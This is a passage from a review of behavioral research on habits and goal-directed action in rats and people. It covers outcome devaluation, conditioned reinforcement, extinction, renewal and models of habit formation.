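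It is less clear why the second response dropped without re-tasting. Balleine and colleagues favor the idea that seeing a lever or chain shortly before the reward excites the animal directly, much as a tone before food would, and that illness removes this excitement immediately. In support, they cite an experiment in which a separately trained signal for food increased the second response in a sequence but not the first. Alternatively, the second response may be linked to the most striking features of the sucrose, which illness devalues first, and re-tasting may extend the devaluation to the features linked to the first response.

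Either way, how far a response is from the food affects the result of a devaluation test. This also helps to explain an earlier disagreement, in which Balleine and Dickinson found that rats needed to re-taste a food before they pressed less for it, and Rescorla found that they didn't. After pressing, Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to push open a panel to reach the food, so the press was an earlier link in the chain than it was in Rescorla's apparatus, which had no panel.

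Incentive learning also suggests a different reading of overtraining. In 1995 Dickinson, Balleine and three colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and tested them when they were less hungry. Moderately trained rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when less hungry. After more extended training, the same experience made no difference, so the pressing looked like a habit.

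Overtrained rats had seemed insensitive to devaluation because of the extra food they had eaten, not their extra pressing. When the team then gave overtrained rats more pellets to eat while less hungry, their pressing fell. If the lever had simply been triggering the press, eating more pellets elsewhere should not have affected pressing. These rats seem to have been goal-directed all along, but after so many meals of pellets while hungry, they needed more evidence that the pellets had become less valuable. The last of the five experiments in Adams's 1982 paper had also suggested that the cause was experience with the food, not practice of the response.

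This explanation works best for changes in hunger. When experimenters pair food with illness until the rat refuses every pellet, the rat has had plenty of chances to learn that the food is bad. If it still presses the lever as much as before, a lack of evidence is a less plausible reason.

In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of food separately from how often it came. Two levers entered the chamber in turn, one delivering pellets and the other vanilla-flavored sucrose. Food became available every 15 seconds on average for one group, and every 90 seconds for most of training for the other. After 15 sessions, the experimenters paired one of the foods with illness. In a second experiment, they changed how long each lever stayed in the chamber, so that the group on the richer schedule received about as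 much food as the leaner group had in the first experiment, and vice versa.

| Total rewards | Food about every 15 seconds | Food about every 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 | Insensitive to devaluation | Sensitive |
| About 470 | Sensitive | Sensitive |

Of the two groups given 1,400 rewards, the one on the leaner schedule was still sensitive to devaluation, even though it had also spent several times as long with the levers available. Neither extensive experience with food nor extensive time with the levers was enough to make rats insensitive in this experiment.

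In a third experiment, each rat earned the same pellets from both levers, one on the rich schedule and one on the lean. Devaluation reduced pressing more on the rich lever, even though that lever had delivered fewer pellets, but the rats still pressed it more than the lean lever afterward. Because the pellets were the same, this difference between the levers must reflect what the rats had learned about them. Hu and colleagues propose that frequent reward strengthens both goal-directed control and habit, in which case a larger effect of devaluation doesn't necessarily mean a weaker habit.

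### The search for the effect in people

Everyday life seems full of habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who follows a familiar route across campus, finds the way blocked, and only then works out another way into the building. They defend the role of habit against researchers who hold that specific goals drive everything people do. However, researchers have struggled to create such habits in the laboratory and show that practice caused them.

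Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first success in 2009. Participants pressed keys at their own pace while abstract images were on a screen, earning two kinds of snack to eat afterwards. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

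De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which longer training failed to produce habits. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it was safe. Students who had 33 training trials for each signal responded no more habitually in the test than students who had two. Two of the other experiments repeated Tricomi's task, with at least 24 people in each group.

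The failures do not show that these people had no habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports that participants in every experiment made some responses for the devalued outcome, with the most in the two experiments that used Tricomi's task. The experimenters could not show that more training increased this responding. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) also found no effect of a fivefold increase in training, although all the training took place in a single session.

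In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a larger test of Tricomi's task, run at several laboratories with a preregistered main analysis. Again, devaluation reduced responding about equally after short and long training. But only about a third of participants cut back on the devalued snack, while the rest pressed about equally for both snacks. Pool's team suggested that one day of training on this task is enough to produce habits, which would leave little for further training to add.

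Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these people were still pursuing the snack. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned. They could save it for later, or think that a high score was the point of the task. In either case, pressing for it was goal-directed. To make devaluation more convincing, the researchers replaced the snacks with images of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training, they told participants in a message that gold would now reduce their earnings.

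With 107 students, longer training again produced no reliable increase in insensitivity (p = 0.166 for the interaction). About two thirds of the students clearly adjusted their responses, compared with about one third in Pool's study. This included 40 of the 52 students who had trained for three days, but only 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If the task produced strong habits within a day, the overtrained students should not have been more flexible.

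Students who still rated the devalued item relatively highly tended to keep responding for it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same tendency when they reanalyzed data from Pool's study and from another attempt to replicate Tricomi's result. But the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.32, so failed devaluation accounts for a small part of the differences between people. The announcement about gold may also have encouraged students to stop and think, which a full stomach does not do.

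A different test has not solved the problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that three days of training did not make people less sensitive to a change in what their responses produced. It argues that the test probably missed habits, since response-time measures suggest that people can form them within three days.

Longer training outside the laboratory has been more successful at producing habits. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave 133 people a smartphone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Opening the game cost a little each time. On the third day for one group, and the tenth for two others, a message told players that their warehouse was full and any gold they found that day would be worthless. Both long-training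 groups reduced their visits significantly less than the short-training group did (p = 0.007 and p = 0.002).

The habit was only partial. The statistical model implies that visits fell by about 88 percent after short training, and by 77 and 72 percent in the two groups with long training. The team's measure of how much each person adapted showed no difference between short and long training (p = 0.87). Still, the study provides better evidence than most laboratory tasks that practice can make people less responsive to what an action earns.

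The other successful approach is to limit the time people have to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. Overtrained participants favored the more practiced set more than moderately trained participants did, but mainly when they responded within about half a second to a second. When they took 2.5 to 3 seconds, the difference largely disappeared. The task tested switching rather than devaluation, so it doesn't show that people ignored an outcome they no longer wanted. But it may explain why Tricomi's task so often fails, since people who can press at their own pace have time to override a habit.

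## Conditioned reinforcers when food stops and when food is devalued

Experimenters can study a habit by counting how often an animal responds. A conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus, so they have to measure its power to reinforce indirectly, with a new-response test such as the two-lever test in the first section. These tests suggest that a stimulus gradually loses this power when food stops following it, but can keep it when the animal comes to dislike the food.

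### How a stimulus comes to reinforce a new response

In the early demonstration with a clicking sound, Skinner gave four rats 60 pairings of food with the noise of the food dispenser. The rats had never earned anything by pressing the lever. Skinner then emptied the dispenser and connected it to the lever, so that pressing produced the noise but no food. The rats pressed about as many times as rats do in extinction after a comparable number of food rewards.

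The pairing stage is Pavlovian conditioning, in which food follows a cue whatever the animal does. The cue has to predict the food to become a reinforcer. Later experimenters gave some rats food without the cue and gave others a cue that signaled no food, and the cue did not become a reinforcer for either group.

Eating the food soon after the cue isn't enough to give the cue value either. In 1980, Richard Beninger and Anthony Phillips paired a tone with food in rats given pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The rats ate the food, but later they did not press a lever more for the tone than for a control stimulus. Animals sometimes show what they learned under a drug only when they receive the drug again, so the experimenters also gave pimozide before the test. The tone still did not reinforce pressing. The drug had apparently prevented the tone from acquiring value.

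An older way to measure a conditioned reinforcer is to see whether it keeps an established response going. In 1938, B. R. Bugelski trained rats to press a lever for food that arrived with a click, and then stopped the food. Rats that still heard the click when they pressed made more presses than rats that heard nothing. The click may have reinforced their pressing, but a simpler explanation is that the rats in silence pressed less because they had lost both the food and the click. Animals tend to respond less when a situation no longer resembles the one they trained in. Testing whether the click can teach a new response avoids this problem, because the rat has never made that response for food.

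Tests that use a new response need their own control. Skinner noticed that pairing the machine's noise with food often made rats press more even when the lever was disconnected from the machine. He thought pressing makes small sounds and movements that resemble the machine's noise closely enough to send the rat to the food tray. Rats may also press just to change the light or sound around them. In many experiments, the second lever therefore produces a control stimulus instead of nothing.

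Drug experiments show why the second lever matters. In early studies, cocaine increased pressing on both levers, so a test with only one lever would have made the cue look more rewarding than it was. Amphetamine delivered into the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, increased pressing for a cue that had signaled food but not for a cue that had occurred at random with respect to food. If the drug had simply made the animals restless, they would have pressed more for both cues.

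### When the food stops

In a new-response test, the cue always arrives without food, so the test extinguishes the cue while measuring its reinforcing power. Skinner described the four rats' records as flattened extinction curves. The rats never pressed as fast as rats typically do at the start of extinction, and the noise lost its reinforcing power as it kept arriving without food.

The error-correction rule from the first section gives a simple model of this decline, with V now standing for the stored value of the cue and R for the food that follows it. If no food comes, R is 0, and each presentation removes a fraction α, the learning rate, of whatever value is left. After n presentations,

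V = (1 − α)ⁿ × the starting value

The table shows how a cue that starts with a value of 1 declines at two learning rates.

| Presentations without food | Value when α = 0.1 | Value when α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The arithmetic is the same as for unrewarded presses, but the rule updates the cue's value instead of the press's. It makes no difference whether the rat or the experimenter turns the cue on, so an experimenter could lower the cue's value by repeatedly presenting it without food in a chamber with no lever.

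Under this rule, prolonged pairing does little to slow a cue's later loss of value. If the cue starts at 0 and food follows it every time, with α at 0.1, its value reaches 0.998 after 60 pairings. Another 60 would add less than 0.002, so the cue would then decline almost exactly as it would have after the first 60. Explaining a cue that became much more durable with extra pairings would require a different model, perhaps one in which the learning rate falls during training.

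The rule describes a stored value, which is not the same as a rate of pressing. In a new-response test the rat is still learning what the lever does while the cue is losing its value, so pressing can rise before it falls. A common measure of the cue's effect can even move in the opposite direction from the cue's value:

preference = (presses for the cue − presses for the control) / (all presses)

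Suppose a rat presses 30 times for the cue and 20 times for the control on one day, then 24 and 8 times on the next. Its preference for the cue rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although it presses less for the cue. Preference can therefore grow over a few days of testing while the reinforcer decays.

A cue can keep reinforcing behavior even if food follows it only occasionally. In one arrangement, an animal has to complete five one-minute intervals to earn food, and the cue marks the end of each. If food is worth 1 and follows one cue in five, the rule implies that the cue's value settles around 0.2 instead of falling to 0. Some cues also remain effective much longer than the table suggests. Patricia Di Ciano and Barry Everitt reported in 2004 that cues associated with self-administered drugs can keep reinforcing a new response for a long time without further pairings.

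Extinguishing a cue does not necessarily extinguish others that got their value from it. Rigoli describes experiments in which rats learned that one cue came before a shock, and then that a second cue came before the first. The experimenters then repeatedly presented the first cue without the shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second cue. This fits the error-correction rule, which changes the value only of a cue that the animal encounters. The result would be surprising if the rats had feared the second cue only because they expected it to lead to a shock.

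### When the food is devalued

Devaluing the food can help show whether a rat wants a cue as an end in itself or only as a means to food. If the cue is only a means, the rat should press less for it afterward. The error-correction rule predicts no change, as long as the rat does not encounter the cue while it learns to dislike the food.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested these predictions in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. As Rigoli describes the procedure, the rats first saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water. The experimenters then devalued the sugar water with lithium chloride and introduced a lever that produced only the cue. The rats pressed the lever despite their aversion to the sugar.

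*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result. In the relevant experiment, 11 rats learned that a 30-second cue came before three flavored sugar pellets. Six of them also learned that no food followed a control cue. For the other five, the control cue had accompanied food but added no information, because another cue already predicted the food. The training took two to three weeks.

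The experimenters then divided the rats into paired and unpaired groups, as in the devaluation test for habits. The paired rats refused the pellets after two or three sessions in their home cages.

For the test, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave each rat a lever and a chain. One produced the food-paired cue for one second, and the other produced the control cue. On average, a rat had to respond twice to get a cue. Over three 30-minute sessions, rats responded more for the food-paired cue than for the control cue (p = 0.043). Devaluation had no detectable effect on how much they responded or on their preference for the food-paired cue (p > 0.621).

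These rats had never made the new response before the experimenters devalued the food, so a habit could not have produced this result, and whatever survived the devaluation was related to the cue.

Burke and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 rats, half of which had damage to the basolateral amygdala, a brain region important for learning what cues predict. As in the first experiment, the undamaged rats' preference for the food-paired cue grew over three days, with no detectable effect of devaluation. The damaged rats showed no preference, whether or not their food had been devalued.

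These experiments, like some of the habit experiments in the previous section, could easily have missed a moderate effect of devaluation because the groups were small. A comparison between groups of five or six rats has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference is nearly two standard deviations. Even if we combine the 11 rats in the first experiment with the 12 undamaged rats in the second, the true difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations to give a good chance of detection.

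The first experiment also provides only modest evidence that the cue reinforced responding at all. The overall result was close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and one of the contrasts that Burke and colleagues mark in their graph reached only p < 0.10. The reported degrees of freedom, which measure how much independent information is available to estimate chance variation, are also odd. With 11 rats in two groups, a test that counts each rat once would have nine, but the reported test has 26. Either the analysis included more rats than the description of the method suggests, or it treated several measurements from the same rat as independent. If it did the latter, the p-value overstates the evidence.

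Another possible weakness is that the rats were in their home cages when they learned to dislike the pellets. As Shipman's precaution in the second section implies, an aversion may not fully carry over to the test chamber, so the rats might have worked for the cue partly because they still expected pleasant food there. Parkinson and colleagues' earlier result makes it less likely that the finding is specific to one laboratory. Better evidence that devaluation can reduce this kind of responding comes from cues linked to one particular food.

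### Cues linked to a particular food

When a cue comes before banana pellets, a rat could learn that something good is coming, that banana is coming, or both. Burke and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of learning in five rats, using two flavors. In a preference test, rats ate similar amounts of each, showing that they liked the flavors equally. After eating their fill of one, they preferred the other, so they could tell the flavors apart.

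The rats first learned that one light came before banana pellets and another light came before pellets of a different flavor, such as grape. (The flavors varied between rats.) The experimenters then added a new sound to each light and followed both combinations with banana pellets. The sound added to the banana light gave the rat no new information, since that light already predicted banana. The rat also expected something good after the grape light, so the sound added to that light was informative only about the flavor, which was now banana instead of grape.

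A version of the error-correction rule shows why this should matter. When a light and a sound occur together, the rat compares the food with what it expects from both:

V(sound) becomes V(sound) + α(R − V(light) − V(sound))

The light has a value of 1 in both cases, and the two flavors are equally good, so R is also 1. The prediction error is 0, so neither sound acquires value. But the unexpected flavor can lead the rat to associate the sound with banana. The experimenters thus aimed to create a sound that predicted a particular food without having general value.

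The rats then had a lever and a chain. One produced the uninformative sound, and the other produced the banana light in some sessions and the sound that had come with unexpected banana in others. The rats worked more for the banana light (p = 0.002) and for the sound linked to unexpected banana (p = 0.006) than for the uninformative sound, and about as much for the linked sound as for the light. If the procedure worked as intended, the linked sound reinforced responding despite having little or no value of its own, so a single stored value can't fully explain conditioned reinforcement.

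A conditioned reinforcer of this kind does seem to depend on the food. Burke and colleagues mention a companion study, presented at a conference, in which devaluing the food abolished normal rats' responding for such a sound. Since devaluation evidently can eliminate responding for a cue, the earlier negative results are harder to dismiss as a failure of the method. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex also abolished responding for the sound but left responding for an ordinary food cue intact.

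An ordinary cue presumably carries information about both a particular flavor and general value, so devaluation should weaken at least part of its effect. Burke and colleagues' results suggest why this may be hard to see. If the link to a particular flavor can by itself support as much responding as an ordinary cue, general value may be able to as well, and losing one of them need not reduce responding much. The results would be equally consistent with a moderate reduction that the experiments were too small to detect.

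### Why rats stop approaching a cue's food but still work for the cue

Devaluation has a much clearer effect on how rats react directly to a cue. Rats that have learned that a cue comes before food react to it, often by going to the food cup. Rigoli describes experiments in which devaluing the food eliminated this reaction to a cue that had come directly before food. The rats still reacted to a second cue that had come before the first cue but had never been followed by food.

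Those experiments measured how the rats reacted to a cue, while Parkinson and colleagues and Burke and colleagues measured what rats would do to produce one. A rat that dislikes the food has little reason to visit the food cup, but it may still find the cue attractive. Burke and colleagues' brain-damaged rats provide some evidence that the two measures can differ. They learned to react normally to the food cue during training but would not work to produce it afterwards. Some of the damage extended beyond the basolateral amygdala, so the result does not tie conditioned reinforcement to that region alone, but it does show that a rat can know that a cue predicts food without treating the cue as a reinforcer.

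Another way to measure a cue's influence is to present it while an animal is already performing a response. If the cue has come before food, it usually makes the animal respond more. Burke and colleagues report that this effect, called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, persists after the food is devalued, even when the effect is specific to one food. In their companion study, however, responding for a cue linked to one food did not persist after devaluation. So we cannot infer a cue's effect on one measure from its effect on another, even when the cue and food are the same.

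A cue that never accompanies food may have no value of its own to preserve. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) first presented pairs of neutral cues, one cue after the other, 12 times per pair without food. They then followed the second cue of one pair with sugar pellets. When they presented the first cue of that pair alone, normal rats went to the food cup more than they did for an unrelated cue (p = 0.046). Food had never followed this first cue, so the rats must have inferred that food might be coming.

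The experimenters then tested 13 of these rats after pairing the pellets with illness in some of them. At the start of the test, the rats with an aversion visited the food cup less during the earlier cue than the others did (p = 0.02). Both groups soon stopped responding. Hart and colleagues argue that if the earlier cue had directly acquired value, some responding should have survived devaluation, but they saw no sign that it had.

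This fits the idea that a cue must be paired with a reward, or with another cue that already has value, before it can acquire value that resists devaluation. But visits to the food cup are a poor test of whether such value remains, because devaluation also eliminates these visits for cues that come directly before food. Testing whether the cue can reinforce a new response would be more informative. Hart and colleagues note that earlier work in the same laboratory also found that cues trained this way do not acquire value.

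### Whether the cue becomes an end in itself

Rigoli takes Parkinson and colleagues' result to show that rats come to value a cue for its own sake. On this account, learning adds the cue to the animal's reward function, which specifies how good or bad each outcome is. Evolution puts food in the reward function, and pairing a light with food can add the light. The light's stored value then affects the animal's decisions, even if the animal no longer wants the food.

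Rigoli allows that a cue directly before food can be both a means and an end. Its role as a means would explain why rats stop reacting to it after the food is devalued, and its role as an end would explain why they still work for it. A cue one step further from food, like the one in the experiments on reactions, would be purely an end. Rats continue to react to such a cue after devaluation, but Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether they will also learn a new response for it.

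A rat might also work for a cue because it expects something good without expecting any food in particular. The cue would still be a means to an end, but an aversion to one kind of pellet would not remove the rat's reason to work for it. Burke and colleagues have a similar interpretation, that an ordinary cue can produce a general positive state that doesn't depend on a specific food. Letting the rats eat their fill of many foods before they work for the cue could test this. If they stopped working, the cue was probably still a means of getting something to eat, although a full rat might also be less active.

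Extinction also limits the sense in which the cue can be an end. A cue usually loses its power when food no longer follows it, whereas a hungry rat goes on liking sugar even if nothing follows it. Rigoli could reply that an animal can lose an acquired end. But if so, "end in itself" means only that the rat works for the cue without taking the food's current value into account. The cue's power still depends on its history with food, which new experiences of the cue can change.

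A cached value has this combination of properties, so it is a reasonable model of what survived devaluation in Parkinson and colleagues' rats. It also predicts that the cue would lose its value if the rat encountered it together with the spoiled food. Suppose that the cue's value is 1, α is 0.1, and the disgusting food counts as −1. Making the rat ill in a separate cage leaves the cue's value at 1. If the experimenters then present the cue with the disgusting food repeatedly, its value falls below zero on the seventh presentation, and the rat should begin to avoid the lever that produces it.

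## Habits when reward stops or the setting changes

When a devaluation test begins, an overtrained rat has no reason to think that pressing has stopped producing food. The test does not measure how long the rat would keep pressing after finding out.

Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont, which ran many of the relevant experiments, has found little evidence that overtrained responses resist extinction, even though everyday habits seem hard to break.

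### Whether habits are harder to extinguish

In the review *Habit and persistence* (2024), Bouton compared goal-directed actions with responses that count as habits on the devaluation test. He found surprisingly little evidence that habits extinguish more slowly, hold up better when the relation between response and reward changes in some other way, relapse more readily, are disrupted less by a change of setting, or are permanent. Habits actually depend more on the setting than goal-directed actions do. The review is selective, and a lack of evidence that habits last longer does not prove that they last equally long.

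Persistence in extinction is hard to compare fairly. Overtrained rats often press faster to begin with, so they may make more unrewarded presses without being more persistent. If one rat slows from 40 presses a minute to 20 while another slows from 20 to 10, the first has made twice as many presses, but both have halved their rate. Overtrained rats have also earned more food, which might slow extinction whether or not they have a habit.

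Bouton concludes that a procedure can make behavior persist without making it habitual. A response extinguishes more slowly if it earned food only some of the time, perhaps because an animal used to unrewarded responses takes longer to notice that the food has stopped. But in Thrailkill and Bouton's experiments with tones, this kind of unreliable reward kept rats' behavior goal-directed.

There is better evidence that habits resist other changes in what a response produces. When each press delayed the next drink, the overtrained head-fixed mice described earlier pressed more than mice with limited training. *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* disputes the usual contrast between habits and goals but allows for this difference. It argues that habits respond to changes in a goal's value and in the chance of attaining it, but perhaps more slowly, because people pay less attention to the consequences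 of routine actions.

Habitual pressing also usually declines when it starts to deliver food the animal dislikes. Steinfeld (2019), in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, ran a reacquisition test with overtrained rats. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed about as much as the others in the first minute, but far less over the whole half hour (p < 0.001).

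*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (Nelson and Killcross, 2013) reports an exception. Rats given eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing at a normal rate even when pressing delivered food again, although they had an aversion to the food and visited the food cup less. Rats given saline instead cut back. The drug may have interfered with learning from the unpleasant food, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary habit would survive the same experience.

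### How unexpected food can undo a habit

Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020) found in *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action* that a single surprise could make an overtrained response sensitive to devaluation again, so habits are not necessarily permanent.

In the first of their three experiments, rats were trained extensively on an interval schedule, some earning grain pellets and others sucrose pellets. In the last session, half the rats earned the other kind of pellet instead. The experimenters then paired the original pellet with illness. This did not affect pressing in the rats that had never switched pellets, so their pressing was a habit. Rats that had switched pressed less if they had an aversion to the original pellets.

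A surprise unrelated to the lever could also make rats sensitive to devaluation. In another experiment, rats with a habit became sensitive after they were given an unrelated food in their home cages for 30 minutes just before the test. They had learned nothing new about the lever, and the food they had just eaten was not the one they disliked.

This second result complicates the use of satiety to test for habits. Feeding an animal its fill before a test also gives it an unexpected meal, which may turn the habit back into a goal-directed action before the experimenter can detect it. Bouton and Broomer's team had trouble finding habits with this method even after extensive training. But satiety does not always have this effect. The overtrained head-fixed mice remained insensitive to devaluation after drinking Ensure for 45 minutes.

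Trask, Shipman and colleagues (2020), in *Some factors that restore goal-direction to a habitual behavior*, tried to explain why rats' heavily trained response had remained goal-directed in Shipman's earlier work. Late in training, those rats had also begun to learn a second response in another chamber. Trask and colleagues suspected that this had undone a habit the rats had already formed.

Four experiments supported this. Earning food for a second response in another chamber made the first response goal-directed again, but spending time in that chamber without food did not. The effect also occurred when the second response earned a different kind of food, and when food in the other chamber was free. But if the second response came only after training on the first had ended, the first remained a habit.

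If any unexpected food can undo a habit, it is unclear why the order should matter. Perhaps the surprise has to come close to a time when the rat performs the response. In the successful experiments, the unexpected food came during a pressing session, between pressing sessions, or just before the test. When the second response came after all training on the first, many days of aversion training could separate the surprise from the next press. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

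These results may help explain why experiments have repeatedly failed to produce habits in people. Bouton (2021) suggests in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that participants in de Wit's experiments may have formed habits that some feature of the procedure then undid. The snacks participants ate before the test in Tricomi's task are an obvious candidate, but people in Tricomi's original study ate snacks too, and those with longer training still showed a habit. Without a way to detect the habit before the surprise, it is hard to tell whether it disappeared or never formed.

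### What happens in a new setting

If a rat learns to press a lever for food in one chamber and stops pressing in a second because no food arrives there, it often starts again when it returns to the first. Psychologists call this renewal. Renewal can also occur in a third chamber, where the rat has never pressed, so leaving the chamber where pressing produced no food can be enough to cause it.

Steinfeld used renewal to test whether an extinguished habit comes back as a habit. The two sets of chambers differed in their floors, markings and smell (vinegar or a menthol ointment). In the first experiment, 32 rats had three sessions in one chamber and earned 30 pellets per session, which is too little training to produce a habit under these conditions. In the second, 16 rats had 12 sessions and earned about 360 pellets. The experimenters then gave half the rats in each experiment an aversion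 to the pellets, using both chambers so that the aversion would not depend on the setting.

Next, the rats pressed without reward in the second chamber, for three 15-minute sessions after limited training and four after extended training. Pressing recovered in both experiments when the rats returned to the original chamber. After limited training, rats with an aversion pressed less than the others (p = 0.004), so pressing had returned as a goal-directed action. After extended training, the aversion made no detectable difference (p = 0.75), so pressing had apparently returned as a habit.

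With eight rats in each group, the second experiment could have missed a reduction in pressing of up to about 0.9 standard deviations, but if anything, the rats with an aversion pressed slightly more than the others. The two experiments provide no evidence that habits are especially prone to relapse, because the goal-directed response also came back. They also don't show which type of response extinguishes faster, because Steinfeld did not train and extinguish both types side by side.

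Unexpectedly, in the first extinction session in the second chamber, the overtrained rats with an aversion pressed much less than the other overtrained rats (p < 0.001), as though the response had become goal-directed as soon as the setting changed. By the next session the difference was no longer reliable, partly because the rats with an aversion seemed to press more than they had the day before. Steinfeld found this hard to explain.

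Steinfeld and Bouton (2020), in *Context and renewal of habits and goal-directed actions after extinction*, report results from the same design and probably the same rats. They also tested rats in a third chamber after extinction in the second. Pressing returned there as a goal-directed action after both limited and extended training, so it returned as a habit only in the chamber where the rats had acquired the habit.

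This change can occur without extinction. In *Renewal of goal direction with a context change after habit learning*, Steinfeld and Bouton (2021) gave rats moderate training in one chamber, then trained the same response in another until it became a habit. After devaluation, pressing was habitual in the second chamber but goal-directed in the first. In another experiment, it was also goal-directed in a third chamber where the rats had never pressed for food.

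The statistical evidence for the contrast between the first two chambers is weaker than this summary suggests. The version of the experiment in Steinfeld's thesis included 15 rats in the analysis. The aversion reliably reduced pressing in the first chamber (p = 0.034) but not in the second (p = 0.23), and the two effects did not differ reliably (p = 0.25). Steinfeld attributed the apparent reduction in the second chamber mainly to one rat that pressed unusually fast, and an analysis less sensitive to extreme scores gave a clearer contrast. Even so, this experiment alone would not establish that the setting determines whether a response is habitual.

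Earlier work by Thrailkill and Bouton suggests that the setting has a more limited effect. In a 2015 experiment that Steinfeld reviews, rats pressed less in a new chamber after both moderate and extensive training. After moderate training, an aversion reduced pressing by about the same amount in both chambers. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| | Presses per minute in the training chamber | Presses per minute in a new chamber |
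|---|---|---|
| Rats that like the pellets | 20 | 16 |
| Rats with an aversion | 8 | 4 |
| Difference | 12 | 12 |

The difference of 12 presses, which depends on the rats wanting the pellets, is the same in both chambers. The pressing that remains after devaluation falls from 8 presses to 4. If that remainder is habit, the new chamber weakened the habit without affecting goal-directed pressing. But in the same experiment, extensively trained rats showed no effect of devaluation, so the new chamber seems to have weakened their habit without making them goal-directed again. The later experiments found a more complete change, and it isn't clear why.

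An extinguished response can also return through resurgence. An animal learns a new response that earns reward while the old one earns nothing, and when the new response stops earning reward too, the animal goes back to the old one. Fujimaki and colleagues (2024), in *Resurgence of goal‐directed actions and habits*, trained rats to press a lever for food for 4 or 16 sessions and then devalued that food. A test without food confirmed that the pressing was goal-directed after 4 sessions and habitual after 16. The rats next learned to press another lever for a different food, and finally neither lever delivered anything.

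Both groups resumed pressing the original lever, but the aversion now reduced pressing even in the overtrained rats, which had previously shown a habit. These rats had begun to take the value of the food into account. Fujimaki and colleagues suggest that habits may depend on the setting, or that learning about a new lever and a new food may have restored goal-directed control. The second explanation resembles the effect of unexpected food in Trask and colleagues' experiments.

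### Whether a habit erases knowledge of the outcome

Most of these treatments restored sensitivity to devaluation without letting the rats relearn that the lever produced the original pellets, so those rats must have kept some of that knowledge while behaving habitually. Trask and colleagues' experiments are less clear on this point because the rats were still earning the original pellets at the lever on the days when the unexpected food arrived. Bouton argues that a habit suppresses this knowledge without erasing it, as the experiments that silenced the infralimbic cortex or dorsolateral striatum had also suggested.

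He presents this as an argument against a recent version of Dickinson's account. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, set out a model that they published the following year as *A theory of actions and habits*. In the model, the strength of a response is a sum:

response strength = goal-directed strength + habit strength

Habit strength comes from prediction errors when food closely follows a response. Goal-directed strength depends on the correlation between pressing and food, as in Dickinson's original account. The animal estimates this correlation from a limited number of recent samples held in memory. Each sample consists of the number of responses the animal made and outcomes it received over a short period. Each new sample replaces the oldest.

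Suppose memory holds four samples. Early in training, a rat makes 5, 20, 10 and 25 presses in successive samples and earns 0, 2, 1 and 2 pellets. The correlation is about 0.95, so the rat has good evidence that pressing faster brings more food. Later, it settles into a steady pace, making 20, 21, 20 and 19 presses and earning 2, 1, 1 and 1 pellets. By then, the early samples have dropped out of memory and the correlation is 0, so the rat has lost the evidence that supported goal-directed control.

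On this model, a rat should become goal-directed again only if it experiences the correlation again. The unexpected meal in the home cage is therefore a serious problem for the model, because the rat doesn't press anything while it eats. Free food in another chamber is no easier to explain, because if the rat's memory includes this food, it will have samples with pellets but no presses, which should weaken the correlation.

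If rats kept a separate memory for each setting, Perez and Dickinson's model would explain why a rat that had formed a habit in the second chamber was goal-directed when it returned to the first. Its samples from early training in the first chamber would have survived the training in the second. But Steinfeld and Bouton also found goal-directed pressing in a third chamber, where the rat had never pressed and so would have no samples. To explain that, the model would also need a rule that let the rat apply what it had learned in one setting to another.

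In Bouton's alternative account, habit learning works like extinction. A rat first learns that pressing produces food, and this knowledge transfers fairly well between settings. With extended practice, it also learns a habit of pressing in a particular setting. There, the habit suppresses the earlier knowledge without erasing it, just as extinction suppresses a response without erasing the original learning. When the setting changes, the suppression lifts and the rat again takes the food's value into account.

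Unexpected food fits this explanation less directly. Bouton suggests that it may act like a change of setting, or that it may make the rat pay attention to its behavior again, in line with the attention account described earlier. Both ideas are plausible, but if any surprise can count as a new setting, the explanation is hard to refute. The evidence that the knowledge survives is stronger than the evidence about what suppresses it. Most of the evidence for survival comes from one laboratory that uses similar training procedures, although brain-silencing experiments provide some independent support.

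### A first step that no longer leads anywhere

In the experiments described so far, a habit persists after its outcome loses value. Experiments on behavior chains come closer to testing whether a habit can persist after losing its immediate consequence. In a chain, one cue signals when to make a first response, another cue signals when to make a second, and the animal must make both to earn a reward. The first response is therefore useful only because it leads to the second.

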